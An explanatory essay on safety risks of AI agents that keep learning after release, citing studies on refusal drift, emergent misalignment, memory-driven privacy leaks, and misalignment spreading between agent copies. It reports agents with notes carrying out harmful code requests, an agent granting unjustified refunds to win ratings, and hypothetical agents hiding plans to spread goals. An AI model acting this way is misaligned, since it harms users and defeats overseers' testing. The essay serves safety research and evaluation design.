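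Tightening the limit to 0.2 points wouldn't help much. If each version answers a separate sample of 1,000 requests, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about one point. The developer would need about 95,000 requests per version for a difference of 0.2 points to reach two standard errors. Drift is much easier to detect by comparing each version with the original, because the drift keeps growing while the chance error stays about the same. If the developer allows a total drift of three points, the agent reaches the limit after 15 updates. At four updates a day, the original safety test therefore expires in less than four days.

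Drift grows this quickly only when the updates push in the same direction. If each one were equally likely to raise or lower the refusal rate by 0.2 points, the typical change after 100 updates would be 0.2 × √100, or 2 points instead of 20.

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured something similar inside a language model. Wu trained the model on seven tasks in a row and checked after each one how far its internal responses to ordinary maths and code questions had moved. Two of the training methods used adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the main ones, and under both the responses kept moving away from their starting point. Under a third method, which changed only a separate memory table, the response to the maths questions moved by about 25% after the first task and then stayed at about that distance.

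Successive changes to the table mostly cancelled out. The square of the total movement was only 15% of the sum of the squares of the separate movements, compared with 40–56% for the adapters. It would have been 100% if the changes had been unrelated to each other. But the table learned difficult tasks less well, and later tasks interfered with earlier ones. Wu measured internal activity on maths and code, which doesn't show what would happen to the model's refusals.

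There is some evidence that safety does drift in one direction. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had two models invent problems and train on their own solutions for 200 steps, and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe answers gradually fell, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. For one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

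Most of these models were small, and they learned from problems they had set themselves rather than from users. An agent trained on users' responses could drift faster or slower. But the results show that a developer can't rely on the changes to cancel out.

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. Researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can cause it too (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). A regression test that covers only the task in the latest update would miss a change like this.

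### How an agent's goals might change

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, defines a continual learner as an agent that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". It raises the concern that these updates could change what the agent is trying to do, as well as how well it does it.

One reason is that companies lose control of the training material after release. They can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour beforehand, but a released agent learns from whatever jobs people give it, and some of those jobs reward bad behaviour. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent with the same incentive might too.

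An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. To complete a long task, it has to judge whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and it might then question its broader aims. It could decide that several of its values are examples of one simpler principle, much as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. An agent that keeps learning could save that conclusion instead of losing it at the end of the session.

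The conclusion could then spread, because copies of an agent may share notes or weight updates. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that ambitious long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because an agent with such a goal benefits from passing it on to other agents. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, considers such spread the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future, though it thought this quite unlikely with the models of the time. It cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This example shows that a strange trait can spread after release, but it is weak evidence about hidden ambitions, since Grok did it in public and people noticed.

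The LessWrong writers think all of these risks are much worse if updates are unbounded and opaque. An agent with unbounded updates can drift arbitrarily far from the version people tested, and if the updates are opaque, nobody can read what it has learned. Notes in ordinary language are safer in both respects, because a developer can search them for worrying conclusions and delete them if the agent has changed too much. But notes are also easier to copy. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few text files could give all of it to another agent without stealing any weights.

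The writers also expect benefits. Readable notes would give people another place to look for signs of trouble. Developers could correct a fault soon after it appeared. An agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, if it was honest. Learning agents might also speed up safety research.

Researchers disagree about much of this. In nine published responses to a survey of AI safety researchers, all the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint for only three of the 18 numerical questions. Eight of the nine researchers expected learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three out of seven expected this to cause significant drift in the first such agents able to do most jobs. The survey is too small to show what the field believes, and its organisers call it low-effort. But the split suggests that the weak point in the argument is the step from thinking about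 a goal to changing it.

### What stored notes do to safety

There is more direct evidence about stored notes than about changing goals. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out that agents with stored notes are already in wide use. The paper proposes ways to test agents that keep learning but contains no new experiments, so the evidence comes from other sources.

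*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five leading agents on nine families of research tasks. Keeping notes and code from earlier tasks made the agents more efficient on average, but only one, Sonnet 4.6, kept a substantial advantage under stricter comparisons. Saving notes and code therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use them well.

It is hard to measure how much harm an agent's memory causes, because violations can increase for other reasons. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent with memory on an old mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's violations, such as revealing private information, mounted over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

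To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They then gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting it remember the test. They counted a violation only if the agent answered safely without its memory and the unsafe material could be traced to something it had stored. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient's question with details from another's records.

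In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to 30–50% for the memory systems that searched most widely through old material, but stayed at about 10–20% for a system that favoured recent material. The researchers had chosen requests likely to cause trouble, so everyday rates would be lower, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. Shuffling the interactions mostly left the trend in place, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

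Notes can also affect decisions they have nothing to do with. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's general preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money. The agents then chose worse tool settings in situations where those preferences didn't apply, at rates of 38–83% across eight models, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. The scenarios were designed to provoke the problem, so these aren't everyday rates either.

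In tests by Shao and colleagues, keeping notes also made a coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The researchers had the agent work through a set of programming problems three times and write down the strategies it learned, then asked it for harmful code.

| What the agent had in its context | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 99.4% | 0.6% |
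| Its notes on programming | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The notes and a reminder to treat them only as a reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The agent's weights were the same in all three cases. A safety test of the model alone would have missed the problem completely.

Notes can also make an agent fail suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 customer-service conversations and tested an agent after every ten. Its behavior was steady for the first 50. Between the 50th and 60th, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety fell sharply. This was one simulation with ten test questions, but it shows why a test schedule that works for gradual drift in weights may be too infrequent to catch sudden failures caused by notes.

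### A guardrail that learns from complaints

Learning after release can also make a system safer. *LiSA* describes a guardrail that improves when users report its mistakes (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026). A guardrail's developers often can't know the local rules in advance, such as which client details one employee may send to another.

LiSA leaves the guardrail's model fixed and changes only a set of written rules, in four steps:

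1. During the day, the guardrail makes its decisions and users report some of the mistakes.
2. At the end of the day, another model turns the reports into general rules, such as that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs.
3. Where similar cases have different correct answers, it also writes narrower rules for each side of the boundary.
4. The next day, the guardrail looks up the rules that seem relevant. If it finds none that it can use, it decides as it did originally.

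The main protection is that the guardrail uses a general rule only when there is enough evidence for it. LiSA counts how often later feedback supports or contradicts the rule, then estimates how low its true accuracy could plausibly be. If a rule has s confirmations and no contradictions, and every accuracy was equally likely at the start, the cautious estimate with a 5% cutoff is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)). That gives 22% after one confirmation, 76% after ten and 94% after 50, while a simple average would give 100% in all three cases.

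Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on simulated streams of cases from three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful behaviour by agents. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They repeated the test with 20% of the reports wrong.

| Guardrail | F1 with correct reports | F1 with 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
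| General rules only (an earlier method, ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the evidence check | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The evidence check made almost no difference when every report was correct, but it prevented more than half of the loss when some were wrong.

These are good results, but the researchers chose at random which reports would be wrong. Real reports may mostly err in the same direction. If many people complain after the guardrail rightly blocks them, their reports will agree, and a bad rule could collect 50 confirmations. The same problem made CodeBot too compliant. Kim and colleagues let the operator demand more evidence for rules that allow an action than for rules that refuse one, which should help. Because the rules are in plain language, an operator could also require a person to approve any new rule that loosens the guardrail.

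### Screening the data and testing again

Removing harmful examples before an agent learns from them is worth doing, but it may not prevent drift, so developers also have to test what the agent learned. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reported that bad examples with little effect by themselves can become harmful when mixed with clean ones.

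For those tests, the most useful comparison is with a fixed version that people have examined thoroughly. Al-Tawaha's method is a good model for agents with notes because the questions stay the same, the agent can't learn from them, and a copy without memory shows how much of the risk comes from the notes. A developer can run a short test after every update and a full one less often. Agents that learn from notes also need a test after any unusual event, such as a sudden rise in refunds.

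Some tests have to stay valid as the world changes. Chan suggests checking relationships that should always hold. For instance, traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them equally well by day and by night in both years. This test doesn't need a new list of correct answers each time the law changes, but it would miss a car that had started to break the law equally often by day and by night.

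Repeated testing becomes impractical when each user has a separate agent that learns from them. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running many copies of the agent through long simulated histories before release, pausing their learning at intervals to test them. The results would be used to train a monitor that predicts which deployed copies are likely to develop problems.

Even a large simulation would leave some uncertainty. If 1% of histories led to unsafe behaviour, a test of 300 simulated copies would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. So even if all 300 copies stay safe, the developer can't confidently rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean 10,000 unsafe agents among a million users. The calculation also assumes the simulated users behave like real ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that tiny differences in experience might lead to very different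 behaviour later, which would make long-range forecasting impossible. They think only experiments can show how serious this problem is.

### Limiting the total drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, and to be retested if it moves further away. Safety margins in cooling plants work similarly, but engineers can measure those limits in degrees, while there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two versions of a general-purpose agent.

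Developers would need separate limits on how much an update can change an agent's answers to the most dangerous kinds of request, as well as an overall limit. If an update changes the answer to one request in 10,000, the average change is tiny, but those requests might all be for help with a weapon.

Training itself could also hold a model close to its starting point. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that a penalty on divergence can keep the effects of bad training data narrow, although training reaches broad misalignment more easily. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules that shrink differences over time. In the earlier example, suppose each update first undid a tenth of the accumulated drift and then added another 0.2 points. The drift would level off at 0.2/0.1 = 2 points, however many updates followed. But pulling the agent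 back toward its starting point would probably also erase some of what it had usefully learned.

Another idea, suggested in the Oxford article, is to find the features inside the model that produce refusals and check after each update that they still work. This might reveal damage before the agent's behaviour changes, and it could take less work than asking thousands of questions. But current methods describe a fixed model, and the article acknowledges that the tools for following these features through continual updates don't exist yet.

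### Keeping new learning separate and slow

A developer can limit the damage from a bad lesson by controlling where the agent stores it. Notes from one customer need not be available to another, and a lesson about tone need not affect the rules on passwords. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that agents store as little as possible by default, in a form that people can review and revoke. Wu would go further and put all new knowledge in a separate table, leaving the main weights unchanged. In Wu's own results, however, the table learned less well and its contents interfered with each other.

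Storing an agent's notes separately won't always keep a bad idea from spreading. If the agent has already copied the idea into a shared codebase, deleting the notes won't remove it from the code, where other agents may read it. To find it, developers would need a record of what each agent wrote and where.

Updates that affect everyone benefit from delay. *RADE* (2026) argues that an agent can adapt quickly in one place without immediately changing everywhere. A correction might go into one user's notes at once, while the weights would change later, only for patterns that prove stable and only after regression tests. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar cycle for robots, which record their successes, failures and human takeovers while they work. Developers then update the software offline, validate it and control its release. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) applies two speeds to safety, updating written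 rules quickly and a guard model's weights more slowly.

Behdin and colleagues want the agent to decide when to update, so they would probably object to a delay. A delay does leave the agent out of date, and a fixed delay of a week would make Cursor's method of learning from fresh responses impossible. But urgent corrections are often local, such as a customer's new address, and notes can handle those straight away. A change to the values or safety behaviour of every copy is rarely too urgent to wait for a test. The delay also has to be long enough for harm to appear, and a week is too short to reveal a security flaw that takes a year to find.

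### What companies report

Pre-approved change plans for medical software require a company to describe future updates, but developers of general-purpose models mostly describe the model as it was at release. Redwood Research looked at the safety reports for leading models from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the risk of misalignment spreading after release. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control but didn't mention spread. Reports on newer models may cover the subject better.

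Redwood thought Anthropic's analysis was largely good, but noted that the report's overall risk assessment didn't refer to it. One of Anthropic's main reassurances was that Mythos was not good enough at making and hiding long-term plans to spread misalignment unnoticed. Redwood largely agreed, but expected that more capable models soon would be. It wants Anthropic to treat the spread of misalignment between copies as a separate risk, and to assess whether the model's motivations will stay stable throughout its use.

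Both changes would make the reports more useful, especially if companies also said when the reports' conclusions would expire. A company could state how many updates, or how much shared memory, the tests had allowed for, and commit to testing again before the agent exceeded that limit.
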